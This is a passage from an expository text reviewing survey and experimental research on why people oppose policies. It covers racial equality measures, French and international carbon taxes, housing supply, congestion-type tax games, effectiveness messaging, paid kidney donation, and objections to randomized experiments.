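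Wodtke tested the argument by comparing white Americans with higher and lower scores on a vocabulary test in the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2010. If education or intelligence made people sincerely committed to equality, higher scorers should support both the principle of racial equality and the policies for it. If it only made them better at defending their group, they should support the principle alone. The sample included over 44,000 people, according to The Society Pages' *Smart Whites Less Racist in Principle, Not Necessarily Policy* (2016).

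High scorers expressed less prejudice, favoured integration more and were more likely to acknowledge discrimination. However, they were generally no more likely to support open housing laws, government aid to black people or extra spending on mainly black schools, and were less likely to support busing and preferential hiring. The differences in prejudice and principle were small or absent among people born long before the civil rights movement, as Jackman's third premise implies.

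This is good evidence that accepting the principle does not by itself lead people to accept the policies, but weaker evidence about their motives. People with large vocabularies may have learned the approved answers faster, or they may be both more tolerant and more suspicious of government, with the two tendencies cancelling out when they consider a policy. Group interest also does not easily explain why black people object to preferences. Black South Africans opposed preferential policies more than they opposed the principle, although they stood to gain from the policies, and Bobo notes that both black and white Americans have rejected quotas.

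Rajasekar and colleagues found that prejudice did not significantly predict the gap between people's scores on principle and on policy. This does not rule out prejudice as a reason for opposing the policies, because a prejudiced person can have a small gap. Someone who scores 5 on principle and 1 on policy has a gap of 4, while a more tolerant person who scores 14 and 7 has a gap of 7. To learn whether prejudice makes people oppose the policies, researchers have to compare people who accept the principle equally.

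If prejudice causes the opposition, reducing it should increase support for the policies. The contact results for white South Africans fit this, and in *Challenging the Stubborn Core of Opposition to Equality*, Dixon, Durrheim and colleagues again found that contact predicted support in a survey of 794 white South Africans. But even white people with black friends may want to keep their advantages. Dixon, Levine and colleagues (2012) accept that reducing prejudice can lessen hostility, but deny that getting groups to like each other is the best remedy for institutional inequality.

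### Objections to government action and racial preferences

Other researchers think many white people mean what they say about equality but sincerely object to the policies. Some of these people want the government to do less in general. Others think it should never treat people differently because of their race, which would make preferential hiring wrong for the same reason as segregation. If this is right, their opposition should depend on what a policy does rather than who benefits, and they should accept measures that don't violate their principles.

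The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Edward Carmines defended this view in 1997, after building experiments about affirmative action into large surveys. They concluded, in words that Bobo quotes, that it is "simply wrong" to think of prejudice as a primary source of opposition to affirmative action. They still found prejudice, with about 22% of their white respondents holding uniformly negative views of black people. They disagree with Sears partly about measurement, since a scale of symbolic racism that includes conservative values may give an unprejudiced conservative a high score.

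The strongest support for their view is that people distinguish between types of policy. In a 1994 Los Angeles survey, most white respondents supported job training and educational help for minorities, but fewer supported preferences in hiring and promotion. Alesina, Ferroni and Stantcheva (2021), in *Perceptions of Racial Gaps, their Causes, and Ways to Reduce Them*, found something similar in surveys of 8,407 American adults in 2019 and 2020, half of them black and half white. Only about a quarter of white respondents, whichever party they supported, and about half of black respondents favoured preferential hiring or college admission.

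The great majority of white Democrats said that the country needed more changes to give black people equal rights, and they supported redistribution from rich to poor far more than white Republicans did, so they cannot have been objecting to government action in general. An objection to racial preferences would explain their answers. So would self-interest, because preferences in hiring and admissions are the policies most likely to disadvantage them or their children.

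Jackman replies that white people appeal to individual merit selectively, when a policy threatens their own position. An experiment by Efrén Pérez and colleagues, which Rajasekar and colleagues describe, gives this some support. After researchers made them feel racially threatened, white Democrats gave more conservative answers about immigration and about college preferences for alumni's children, but not about spending on science education or infrastructure. Feeling threatened should not make someone who objects to all departures from merit more protective of places for alumni's children.

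Beliefs about race also seem to affect views on policies that never mention it. Alesina and colleagues found that people who blamed black people's poverty on lack of effort were less supportive of general redistribution, while blaming poverty in general on lack of effort mattered much less. Respondents tended to think that more than half of welfare recipients were black, when the true share was no more than a quarter. An objection to big government should not depend on which poor people someone has in mind. An objection to racial preferences cannot explain opposition to an open housing law, which only forbids discrimination, though a belief in property rights might.

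### Beliefs about the causes of inequality

People who agree about equality and don't object to government action may still disagree about why black Americans are poorer. Those who blame discrimination have reason to expect a policy against it to help, while those who blame lack of effort will expect less from the same policy and may also think its beneficiaries don't deserve it. On this account, support should depend more on what people think causes inequality than on how large they think it is, and changing their beliefs about the cause should change their support.

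The surveys by Alesina and colleagues fit the first prediction well. Beliefs about present racism and discrimination accounted for 37% of the difference between Republicans and Democrats in support for race-targeted policies, and beliefs about the effects of slavery and past discrimination for another 20%. Perceptions of how far black people lag behind economically accounted for only 4%. About 40% of the difference remained unexplained. One of the questions about present racism was whether it is a serious problem, which may also matter, since people who say yes have come close to saying that somebody should do something about it.

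To test whether beliefs change support, Alesina and colleagues showed some respondents one of three short videos before asking for their views:

| Video | Beliefs about the size of racial gaps | Support for race-targeted policies |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white children's chances of moving up the income ladder | Changed | No significant change |
| The earnings gap since the 1970s | Changed | No significant change |
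| How past and present racism holds black people back | Changed | Rose on average |

The increase after the video on racism equalled 15% of the difference between black and white respondents. Among white Democrats, it equalled 36% of that difference. White Republicans did not become more supportive, and they became less likely to blame black poverty on slavery and discrimination. Some of them seem to have distrusted the source. The results for white Republicans were somewhat more positive when the researchers left out everyone who called the survey left-wing, although people may call a survey biased because they already disagree with it.

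The researchers chose at random who saw each video, so watching the video caused the rise in support. It's less certain that it did so by changing beliefs about causes, because the video followed a black child and a white child through life and may have worked by arousing sympathy. The comparison between videos is also imperfect, because the two about the size of the gaps ran in 2019 and the one about racism ran in June 2020, just after a police officer murdered George Floyd, when white Americans' racial attitudes were shifting.

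Someone who favours the prejudice explanation can accept all of these results and say that prejudice produces the beliefs. Alesina and colleagues discuss the possibility that people keep believing that society is fair because the belief is useful to them. Beliefs about causes evidently matter, but a person can accept the usual explanation and still reject the usual policies. Wodtke's high scorers acknowledged more discrimination than other white people but were not more supportive of policies against it.

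### Opposing one policy and opposing all of them

A person who rejects racial quotas may support other means to racial equality, such as job training, strict enforcement of discrimination law or more money for poor schools. As with taxes and spending, poll totals for separate policies can't show how many people oppose all of them.

At least half of the Americans who answered Rajasekar and colleagues' policy questions in 2014 must have given a favourable answer to at least one of the five. The median score was 5, and someone with no favourable answers could score at most 3. Three questions gave 1 point for a mildly unfavourable answer, while the other two, on affirmative action in college admissions and anti-discrimination law, gave no points to opponents or people without an opinion. The favourable answer may not have been very demanding, since supporting the enforcement of existing anti-discrimination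 law would count.

In the surveys by Alesina and colleagues, many respondents from both parties and both races agreed that government should reduce unequal opportunities between black and white children. This is closer to a goal than a policy, because the question did not mention what the government would do or who would pay. The Los Angeles figures for training and education are better evidence that many white people accept a concrete means.

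Some economists doubt that such measures, which ignore race, can achieve equality on their own. Even if they are right, a voter who believes that training is enough has an ordinary reason to reject preferences, because she thinks a better means is available. Other voters think there is little left to achieve. Fewer than a third of white Republicans told Alesina and colleagues that the country needed more changes to give black people equal rights. Someone who wants only equal rights for black people, and thinks they already have them, will not see any policy as bringing that goal closer.

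## Doubt that the means would work

A voter can want lower emissions and oppose a carbon tax because she thinks it would barely reduce them. Like the New Yorkers who doubted that a toll would reduce traffic, she is consistent even if she is wrong. She may care about the climate as much as an economist who supports the tax, and disagree only about whether it would work.

Her preferences would be incoherent if she shared the economist's expectations, had no other objection and still opposed the tax. To tell incoherence from doubt that a policy would work, researchers have to ask people what they think it would do. Better still, they can change some people's expectations and see whether their support changes too.

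### French beliefs about a carbon tax

In late 2018 the "yellow vest" protests broke out in France over fuel prices, and the government dropped its plan to keep raising the carbon tax. A few months later, Douenne and Fabre asked 3,002 French people about an increase that would give the money back (*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, 2020). The plan would add €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide to the tax, or about 11 cents to a litre of petrol, and pay every adult €110 a year. Only 10% approved and 70% disapproved.

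Most respondents also expected bad results from it. Douenne and Fabre compared their expectations with estimates from official data on what French households spend on energy:

| Belief | Share who held it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| My household would gain money | 14% | 70% of households would gain |
| The poorest households would benefit | 19% | Poorer households would gain more than richer ones |
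| The plan would reduce pollution and fight climate change | 17% | French emissions would fall by about 0.8% a year |

After adjusting for household size, the average gain would have been €24 a year, but respondents expected an average loss of €89. Someone who believes a tax will lose them money, hurt the poor and do nothing for the climate has good reason to oppose it.

The last row of the table is harder to call a mistake, because some of the doubters may have had no factual disagreement with the experts. When Douenne and Fabre asked how much people would cut back if fuel became more expensive, the average answer was close to economists' estimates for transport and above them for heating. Almost half of those who thought the plan ineffective expected a stronger response than economists do. They may have thought the plan was too small. The 0.8% reduction is only 0.01% of the world's emissions,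 and a person who knows this can reasonably say that the tax would not be effective in fighting climate change.

Distrust of the government could explain some of the pessimism about money. The survey presented the plan as something the government was studying, and a household that never received the €110 would only pay more for energy. Douenne and Fabre cite American research in which 51% did not trust their government to pay out such a dividend. If many French respondents shared that distrust, it was reasonable for them to expect a loss.

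### Changing beliefs about the tax

Douenne and Fabre asked respondents about their heating, the size of their home and how far they drove, and used the answers to predict whether each household would gain or lose. They then told about two thirds of the sample the prediction for their household, and said that such predictions were right in five cases out of six.

In *Online Appendix — Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, Douenne and Fabre show that people accepted bad news much more readily than good news. Of those who had expected to lose and then learned that they would probably gain, 12% accepted it, 18% changed their answer to "unaffected", and 70% still expected to lose. About four fifths of those who had expected to gain accepted a prediction that they would lose, but there were only about 33 such people, so the true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 91%.

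Someone who was already more than five sixths sure of losing should still think a loss more likely than a gain, even when a method that is right five times out of six predicts a gain. But few people can have had good grounds for being so sure. The method was right 99% of the time for households with large predicted gains or losses, yet these households were no more willing to believe a predicted gain. People who already opposed the tax were also slower to correct their mistakes, which suggests that opposition to a policy can cause doubt as well as result from it.

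To find out whether beliefs affect support, Douenne and Fabre used a second set of plans that paid the dividend only to people with incomes below a certain level. They varied the cut-off at random. A person whose income was higher than that of 35% of the population, for example, had an equal chance of seeing a plan for the bottom 40%, which would pay her, or the bottom 30%, which would not. In the plan for the bottom 20%, 43% of the people who would receive the dividend accepted the tax, compared with 36% of those who would not. (Accepting here means giving any answer except "no".)

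The 7-point difference looks small because many people who would receive the dividend still expected to lose. If eligibility convinced only 14 in every 100 people that they would not lose, and mattered for no other reason, the extra 7 supporters would all come from those 14. Being convinced would then have raised the probability of acceptance by 7/14, or 50 percentage points. Using the real data and adjusting for income, Douenne and Fabre found an effect of about 50 points. They used a similar method to study beliefs about the environment, showing randomly chosen respondents a statement that scientists agree a carbon tax would reduce pollution. Believing that the plan would work raised acceptance by about 40 points.

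These effects are large enough to suggest that many opponents meant what they said about the tax. In the 2020 version of the study, Douenne and Fabre also estimated that approval would reach 90% if everyone had accurate beliefs about the plan, but this estimate is much less reliable. It relies partly on a correlation, because telling people that the plan would help the poor did not convince them and so left no experimental effect to measure. The effects on acceptance also come from people whose minds were relatively easy to change, and the rest might react differently. *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), the published version, concludes more cautiously that changing beliefs can substantially increase support.

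Opposition to the tax would be puzzling in people who agreed with the experts that it would work, help the poor and leave them personally better off. The survey suggests that there were very few such opponents. Douenne and Fabre estimate that approval was 97 points higher among people who held all three beliefs than among people who held none. This doesn't prove that the beliefs came first, because people who like a policy may say yes to every favourable statement about it.

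### Climate policies in twenty countries

France was an unusual place to ask about a carbon tax just after the yellow vest protests. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) put similar questions to 40,680 people in 20 countries, which produce 72% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. In every country, about three quarters or more said climate change was an important problem. They also asked about a carbon tax with cash payments, a ban on combustion-engine cars, and a green infrastructure programme.

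The same three beliefs predicted support for these policies: whether a policy would reduce emissions, how it would affect poorer households, and how it would affect the respondent's own household. Knowledge of the causes and consequences of climate change did not significantly predict support. Concern about climate change did not either, probably because most people were already very concerned.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also ran an experiment with two videos. One described the effects of climate change in the viewer's country. The other explained how the three policies work, including how they would affect emissions and who would gain or lose. Some respondents saw one video, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. The climate video made people more willing to sign a petition and to donate part of a possible lottery prize to fight deforestation, but it did not substantially change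 their views on the policies. The policy video increased support for the policies.

The support rule predicts this result for people who doubt that a policy works. If a voter values the goal at 100 and thinks a policy would raise its probability by 0.01, the policy is worth 1 to her. If a film frightens her into valuing the goal twice as much, the policy is still worth only 2. If a film instead convinces her that the policy would raise the probability by 0.2, the policy is worth 20. However, the video about the policies covered fairness as well as emissions, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase in support came from beliefs about effectiveness.

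The samples were also less representative in middle-income countries, where the people who answered online were more educated and more urban than the general population. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, but reweighting cannot add the views of people who are never online.

### House prices and new building

Most economists expect new homes to hold down prices, but many voters do not. In *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (2022), Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija surveyed residents of American cities and suburbs. Nearly all renters, and even a majority of homeowners, said they wanted lower prices and rents in their city. But only about 30% to 40% of respondents predicted that a 10% increase in the region's supply of homes would lower prices and rents.

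The respondents generally answered correctly about supply and demand in other markets, so their doubts seem to be specific to housing. These doubts are understandable, because new flats usually go up where rents are already rising and are often expensive themselves. The people who move into them leave cheaper homes for others, but nobody in the neighbourhood sees that happen.

Renters who doubted that more supply lowers prices were less supportive of construction. A renter who wants lower rent but thinks new flats would raise it is consistent in opposing them. Homeowners are a less clear case, because they would lose money if prices fell. Some homeowners who said they wanted lower prices may have been giving the answer that sounded generous.

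In *Do Housing Supply Skeptics Learn?* (2024), the same researchers later tested whether people could learn how the housing market works. Several kinds of information improved people's understanding and raised support for loosening building restrictions. An educational video from an advocacy group was the most effective. Support rose among both homeowners and renters. If homeowners had opposed building in order to keep prices high, learning that building lowers prices should have made them more opposed.

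### Neglecting how other people will react

A policy often works by changing what other people do. A congestion toll speeds up a driver's journey only if it keeps other drivers off the road, and a driver who expects to pay $9 to sit in the same traffic will oppose it. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment on this mistake, in which people played games for money and voted on the rules.

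The table below shows one player's earnings in an example of the kind of choice they faced. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The policy is a tax of 1 on cooperating and 4 on defecting, and nobody gets the tax back.

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | She cooperates, the other defects | She defects, the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 9 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Tax | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

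The tax lowers every number in the table, but it would leave both players better off:

1. Without the tax, a player earns 2 more by defecting, whatever the other one does. Both defect and earn 5.
2. With the tax, a player earns 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other one does. Both cooperate and earn 8.
3. A voter who foresees that both players will change compares 5 with 8, and votes for the tax.
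4. A voter who expects to change but thinks the other player will carry on defecting compares 5 with 2, and votes against it.

In the experiment, a majority voted against policies of this kind and for policies with the opposite effect, which gave everyone an immediate benefit but led people to stop cooperating. Dal Bó and colleagues found that participants underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's behaviour, and that this mistake affected how they voted.

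The laboratory removes many of the other reasons for opposing a policy. The players know exactly what the tax costs, have no government to distrust, and have no poor households to worry about. The voter in step 4 wants to earn as much as possible and votes accordingly, so her preferences are coherent. Her mistake is about other people, since the numbers that would give her a reason to cooperate would give the other player the same reason.

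It is less clear how much opposition outside the laboratory comes from this mistake. This explanation doesn't fit the French survey well, because respondents either predicted the response to higher fuel prices roughly correctly or overestimated it. It seems more plausible for opposition to congestion tolls, where the main benefit to a driver comes from what other drivers do.

Overlooking consequences can also make people like a policy too much. In *Side effects may include* (Rodriguez and Oppenheimer, 2025), 95 people rated how effective various policies would be, such as bonuses for teachers whose pupils get higher test scores. They then wrote down two good and two bad consequences of each policy and rated it again. Ratings fell by an average of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that people had thought of the benefits from the start but not the drawbacks. The habit of overlooking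 indirect effects leads people to reject a good policy in the tax game, where the cost is obvious and the benefit is indirect, and would lead them to accept a bad policy when the benefit is the obvious part.

### Telling people that a policy works

If doubt is a common reason for opposition, evidence that a policy works should increase support. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies and their impact* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined experiments that tested this, mostly on health and environmental policies in the United States. In 35 studies with 30,858 participants, evidence that a policy works raised support by 0.11 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 54%. In 10 studies with 5,078 participants, evidence that a policy fails or does harm reduced support by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 44%.

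All the experiments assigned people to groups at random, but Reynolds and colleagues rated 26 of the 35 studies of favourable evidence as having a high risk of bias, mainly because researchers had not checked that their measures of support were valid. Leaving out those 26 barely changed the estimate. The result for unfavourable evidence is less secure, because only three studies of it had a lower risk of bias, and together they showed no clear effect.

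Reynolds, Archer and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of such evidence in an experiment in England, reported in *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption of alcohol*. They asked each of 7,058 people about one policy to reduce drinking, smoking or snacking. The policy was a higher price, a smaller serving or packet, a graphic warning label, or a ban on sales in corner shops. One group read only a description of the policy, a second also read that research shows it will work, and a third read that it will reduce the behaviour by 10%. Support was 60% in the first group, 63% in the second and 65% in the third. The difference between the second and third groups was too small to be sure that the number had helped.

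Even after reading that research had shown the policy to work, most readers said that it would not. They may have had some reason to doubt the claim, because the message was a single sentence and did not say who had done the research.

### A strong correlation and a small effect

In the English experiment, perceived effectiveness predicted support better than age, sex, education or whether people smoked, drank or snacked. Each extra point of perceived effectiveness on a seven-point scale went with 0.6 to 0.8 extra points of support. Yet evidence of effectiveness raised support by only a few percentage points.

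Reynolds and colleagues suggest two explanations. The evidence may have changed few people's beliefs, and some of the correlation may arise because people who like a policy conclude that it must work. The researchers had no direct evidence for the second explanation.

The first explanation can account for the small effect by itself, because support rose about as much as the small change in belief would predict. Averaged over the twelve combinations of policy and behaviour, perceived effectiveness was 3.49 out of 7 without evidence, 3.69 with the plain statement and 3.77 with the number. Multiplying the increases over the no-evidence score by 0.6 to 0.8 gives a predicted rise in support of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. Support actually rose by 0.19 with the plain statement and 0.17 with the number.

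The calculation is rough, because chance could shift each of these increases by about 0.1. People may also take a favourable message as a hint about which answers the researchers want, and give slightly higher ratings on both questions. The calculation therefore does not rule out the second explanation, but it means that a small effect on support is poor evidence that beliefs are unimportant.

In the French data, the statement about scientific agreement raised the share of people who did not call the tax ineffective by about 5 percentage points. If each person it persuaded became 40 points more likely to accept the tax, overall acceptance would rise by only 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. Here too, changing a person's belief can greatly affect whether they accept the tax, even if an information campaign barely changes overall acceptance.

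Support also depends on many things besides effectiveness. In the English experiment, 68% of those who read no evidence supported selling cigarettes in smaller packs, although they rated its effectiveness at only 3.2 out of 7 on average. A policy that places little burden on people may seem worth trying even if it will probably fail.

People can also oppose a policy that they expect to work. Espinosa and Nassar (2021), in *The Acceptability of Food Policies*, asked 600 British people about six ways to discourage certain snacks: a label, an information campaign, taxes of 10, 30 and 50 pence, and removal from the market. At any given level of coercion, people favoured a policy more if they thought it would be effective. But they judged the more coercive policies both more effective and less acceptable. Only 20% would have voted to take very sugary snacks off the market, compared with about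 60% for snacks made with palm oil or eggs from caged hens. Removing a snack from the market is about as sure a way as any to stop people eating it, so most of those who voted no on sugar must have had an objection other than doubt that the ban would work.

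## Moral objections to the means

Some people accept that a policy would work but oppose it because they think it is wrong. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) reports that about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney in 2018 and that several thousand die each year because they cannot find a donor. Some economists calculate that paying donors could clear the waiting list within a few years, but federal law has banned such payments since 1984. Opponents argue that payment would exploit poor people and that nobody should put a price on part of the body.

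Someone who wants fewer patients to die can consistently oppose payment, whether she weighs the wrong against the benefit or refuses to weigh it. Her position is harder to defend if her objection disappears when a researcher rewords the question, or if she ignores how many people get hurt.

### Harm from acting and from not acting

*Omission bias* means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied it with an imaginary flu epidemic. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from the flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Ritov and Baron asked participants for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their child.

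If the flu kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, a parent who only wants her child to survive should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than that. Most participants set their limit well below 9 in 10,000. A parent whose limit is 5 in 10,000, for example, would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, and so raise her child's risk of dying by 4 in 10,000.

*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012), a republished version of the study, also describes a vaccine that was dangerous mainly to children in a "risk group". The average risk was the same as before, and parents could not find out whether their child was in the group. People became even more reluctant to vaccinate, though apparently not because they assumed their own child was in the group. Ritov and Baron think people were overextending rules that usually make sense, such as finding out more before acting.

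Fear of regret may also play a part. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (1995), Ritov and Baron found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine if the person deciding would later learn the outcome. A parent who would blame herself more if her child died from the vaccine than from the flu has another reason to refuse it. But if that is why she refuses, she is putting her child in more danger to spare herself guilt, which few parents would defend.

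Not everyone shows the bias. In another experiment, participants compared two endings to a story about John, who hoped that his tennis rival Ivan would eat a salad dressing that would make him ill. In one ending, John recommended the dressing. In the other, Ivan chose it before John could speak, and John said nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended it, nobody thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet, and the other 23 saw no difference.

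Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies demonstrate either an omission or a bias. One reason for doubt is that people asked to name the highest risk they would accept may pick a number that sounds safe, without comparing it with the risk from the flu. If so, some of them would accept a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 once a doctor showed them both risks.

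### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

A parent who would accept a risk of 5 in 10,000 but not 6 is still weighing risks, even if she counts deaths from the vaccine too heavily. Other people refuse to make trade-offs at all. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) define *protected values* as values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Researchers usually measure them by describing an act, such as letting a species die out, and asking whether it would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. People who say no benefit could be great enough have a protected value.

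Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that it is coherent to say these people value the species infinitely. Under the support rule, an infinite value multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Someone who valued human life infinitely would have to support every measure with the slightest chance of saving a life, whatever its other consequences. She would also have no reason to prefer a measure with a 90% chance of saving someone to one with a 1% chance, since both benefits would be infinite.

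Baron and Spranca avoid this problem by proposing that protected values come from rules about actions. Lim and Baron give "do not kill" and "do not harm the environment" as examples. A person can obey a rule against killing without spending everything she owns on saving lives.

In 2000 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues used the term *taboo trade-off* for exchanging something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. They measured how people react when somebody else considers one. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's operation or spend the money on the hospital's other needs, then rated him and their own outrage. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him if he took a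 long time.

People may say "never" about a protected value when they mean "hardly ever". In one set of experiments, people claimed that quantity made no difference to their protected values, but they expressed those values less when the violation was small or unlikely. A better test is to increase the benefit step by step and see whether people eventually accept the violation.

### Paying kidney donors

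In late 2017, Elias, Lacetera and Macis surveyed 2,666 American adults about paying kidney donors. A survey firm had chosen the sample to match the population by sex, age, race and education. After reading about kidney failure and the current ban on paying donors, each person considered one payment scheme. The researchers chose at random whether the donor would get $30,000 or $100,000, whether it would be in cash or in a form such as tax credits and tuition vouchers, and whether a public agency or the patient would pay.

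Everyone then chose between the scheme and the current system five times. The first time, they had to assume that the scheme would lead to 19,000 transplants a year, roughly the number at the time and half of what patients needed. The number rose with each question, up to 38,000, which would have met the whole need. Because each question specified the number of transplants, doubts about whether payment works should have had little effect on the answers.

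| Answers to the five questions | Share of people |
|---|---|
| For payment every time | 46% |
| Against payment every time | 21% |
| Against at first, but for it once the gain was large enough | 18% |
| For at first, but against it when the gain was larger | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

The 18% who switched from no to yes disliked payment on moral or other grounds, but weighed that against the benefit. Mario Macis told Ercolano (2019) that they don't like paying donors, but would accept it "if you tell me it can save a lot of lives". Almost 40% of them switched at the first increase, while 15% switched only when the scheme would meet the whole need.

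Elias and colleagues interpret the answers with a version of the support rule. A person supports a scheme if

value of the scheme itself + value of each extra transplant × number of extra transplants > 0

The first term is negative for someone who thinks payment is wrong. Suppose it is −30 for one person, who values every 1,000 extra transplants at 3. She will support the scheme only if it produces more than 10,000 extra transplants. Another person values transplants just as much, but his first term is −90. He would need more than 30,000 extra transplants, and the survey's figures went no higher than 19,000, so he says no all five times.

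His answers look the same as those of someone who would refuse at any number. The 21% therefore include everyone with an absolute objection to their scheme, and perhaps some people who object strongly but would accept it for a larger benefit.

Many of the 21% also seem to have objected to a particular scheme rather than to payment in general. Only 10% of people said no every time when the scheme offered $30,000 in non-cash benefits from a public agency, but 30% did when it offered $100,000 in non-cash benefits from the patient. The researchers assigned schemes at random, so roughly a fifth of people must have been willing to accept the agency's scheme at some level but not the patient's at any level.

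The amount and form of the payment had little effect on average support, but who paid had a large effect. When a public agency paid, 64% supported the scheme even if it produced no extra transplants, about the same as the 63% who supported it when the patient paid and it met the whole need. In an earlier experiment, *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, the median respondent would accept payments by an agency if they raised the kidney supply by 6 percentage points, but would accept private payments only if they raised it by 30 points.

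To find out why, Elias and colleagues had about half the participants rate their scheme on six moral questions, such as whether it exploited donors or violated human dignity. The main objection to payment by patients was that it would be unfair to other patients, presumably because poor ones could not afford a kidney. The scheme, the number of transplants and the person's background together accounted for 5% of the variation in support. Adding the moral ratings raised this to 30%. This is a correlation, and people who dislike a scheme for other reasons may also call it unfair.

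People who switched to supporting payment also judged it less immoral as the number of transplants rose. Perhaps they think saving lives is part of what makes a scheme moral, or they adjusted their moral ratings to fit their choices. The ratings of people who gave the same answer all five times hardly changed.

Participants gave nothing up by objecting in the survey, so the researchers also offered most of them an extra dollar if they let the researchers give another dollar to a foundation that favours compensating donors. Of those who had opposed payment every time, 21% accepted, compared with 43% of the others. So some opponents were willing to forgo a dollar for their view. But 57% of the other participants also turned the offer down, so a refusal is only weak evidence of a principled objection.

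Asking about increasing numbers in sequence may have encouraged people to change their answers. To check this, the researchers asked each person in a separate group about only one level, and support rose with the number of transplants at much the same rate.

### Accepting two treatments but not the experiment

People who reject payments for kidneys object to something the current system does not include. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied a stranger objection in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. They asked whether people who would accept either of two treatments for everyone would also accept an experiment to find out which is better.

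In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Participants read one of several versions of what he did next. He printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, put up posters in every treatment room, or randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge scored 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment scored only 2.74.

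The experiment also scored lower in stories about genetic tests, self-driving cars, pension plans, health workers, poverty and teachers' well-being, though not in one about basic income. Clinicians at Geisinger, a large American health system, disliked experiments about as much as the public did. In an earlier survey, 98% of 126 Geisinger employees agreed that safe and effective care requires a health system that continually learns from its own practice. The clinicians were not necessarily among those surveyed, but agreement was so high that many of the clinicians who objected to experiments probably shared this goal.

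Meyer and colleagues tried to rule out ordinary reasons for objecting, such as a dislike of leaving treatment to chance. In one story, patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, and some doctors prescribed one blood pressure drug while others prescribed another. Chance therefore decided which drug a patient got even without an experiment. People still rated the experiment lower, but the difference was about 30% smaller than in a similar story without the walk-in clinic, and much smaller still when the researchers repeated the study with a different group.

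In the four studies where the researchers classified participants' explanations of their ratings, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for the patients' consent or told them about it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made this complaint, though nobody had asked those patients either. Another 24% objected to experimenting as such, some saying that the doctor was treating people like guinea pigs. About one in ten thought that experts already knew, or should know, which treatment was best.

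### Whether people really object to experiments

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that people object to the options an experiment contains rather than to experimenting. Suppose that 30% of diners cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. If a restaurant serves everyone the same dessert, dairy or peanut, 30% object. If it chooses between the two at random for each diner, 60% object, although nobody minds the randomness. An experiment should therefore count as unpopular only if people rate it below the option they personally like least.

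Each participant in the original studies rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate this by pairing ratings from different people. To guide the pairing, they surveyed another 99 people to measure how closely one person's ratings of two policies tend to agree. In the seven stories they reanalysed, experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less popular policy in each pair scored 3.44, so the dislike of experiments disappeared.

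They did not reanalyse the two medical stories, but they had other objections to them. The hospital director seems to know about both reminders only in the experiment, yet he withholds one from each patient for no stated reason. The doctor who runs a drug trial seems less sure of what he is doing than one who simply prescribes a drug, and he may be breaking the law.

Meyer's team replied with new data in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). The team had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment side by side, to compare the experiment with each person's least favourite policy.

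| Story | Least favourite policy (average) | Experiment (average) | Objected only to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Genetic tests | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Pension plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

This is a good answer to the dessert example. The reanalysis had found no dislike of experiments in the stories about genetic tests and pension plans, among others, but the dislike appeared in both once the same people rated every option. People who see all the options together can also tell that the director knows about both reminders whatever he does. This doesn't remove the worry about the doctor, who still seems unsure only when he runs a trial.

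The last column is less reliable than the averages. It counts anyone who rated the experiment 1 or 2 and both policies 3 or higher, so someone who rated both policies 3 and, by chance, the experiment 2 would count as objecting. People also disagreed about the experiment, which 44% ranked as the worst option and 37% ranked as the best.

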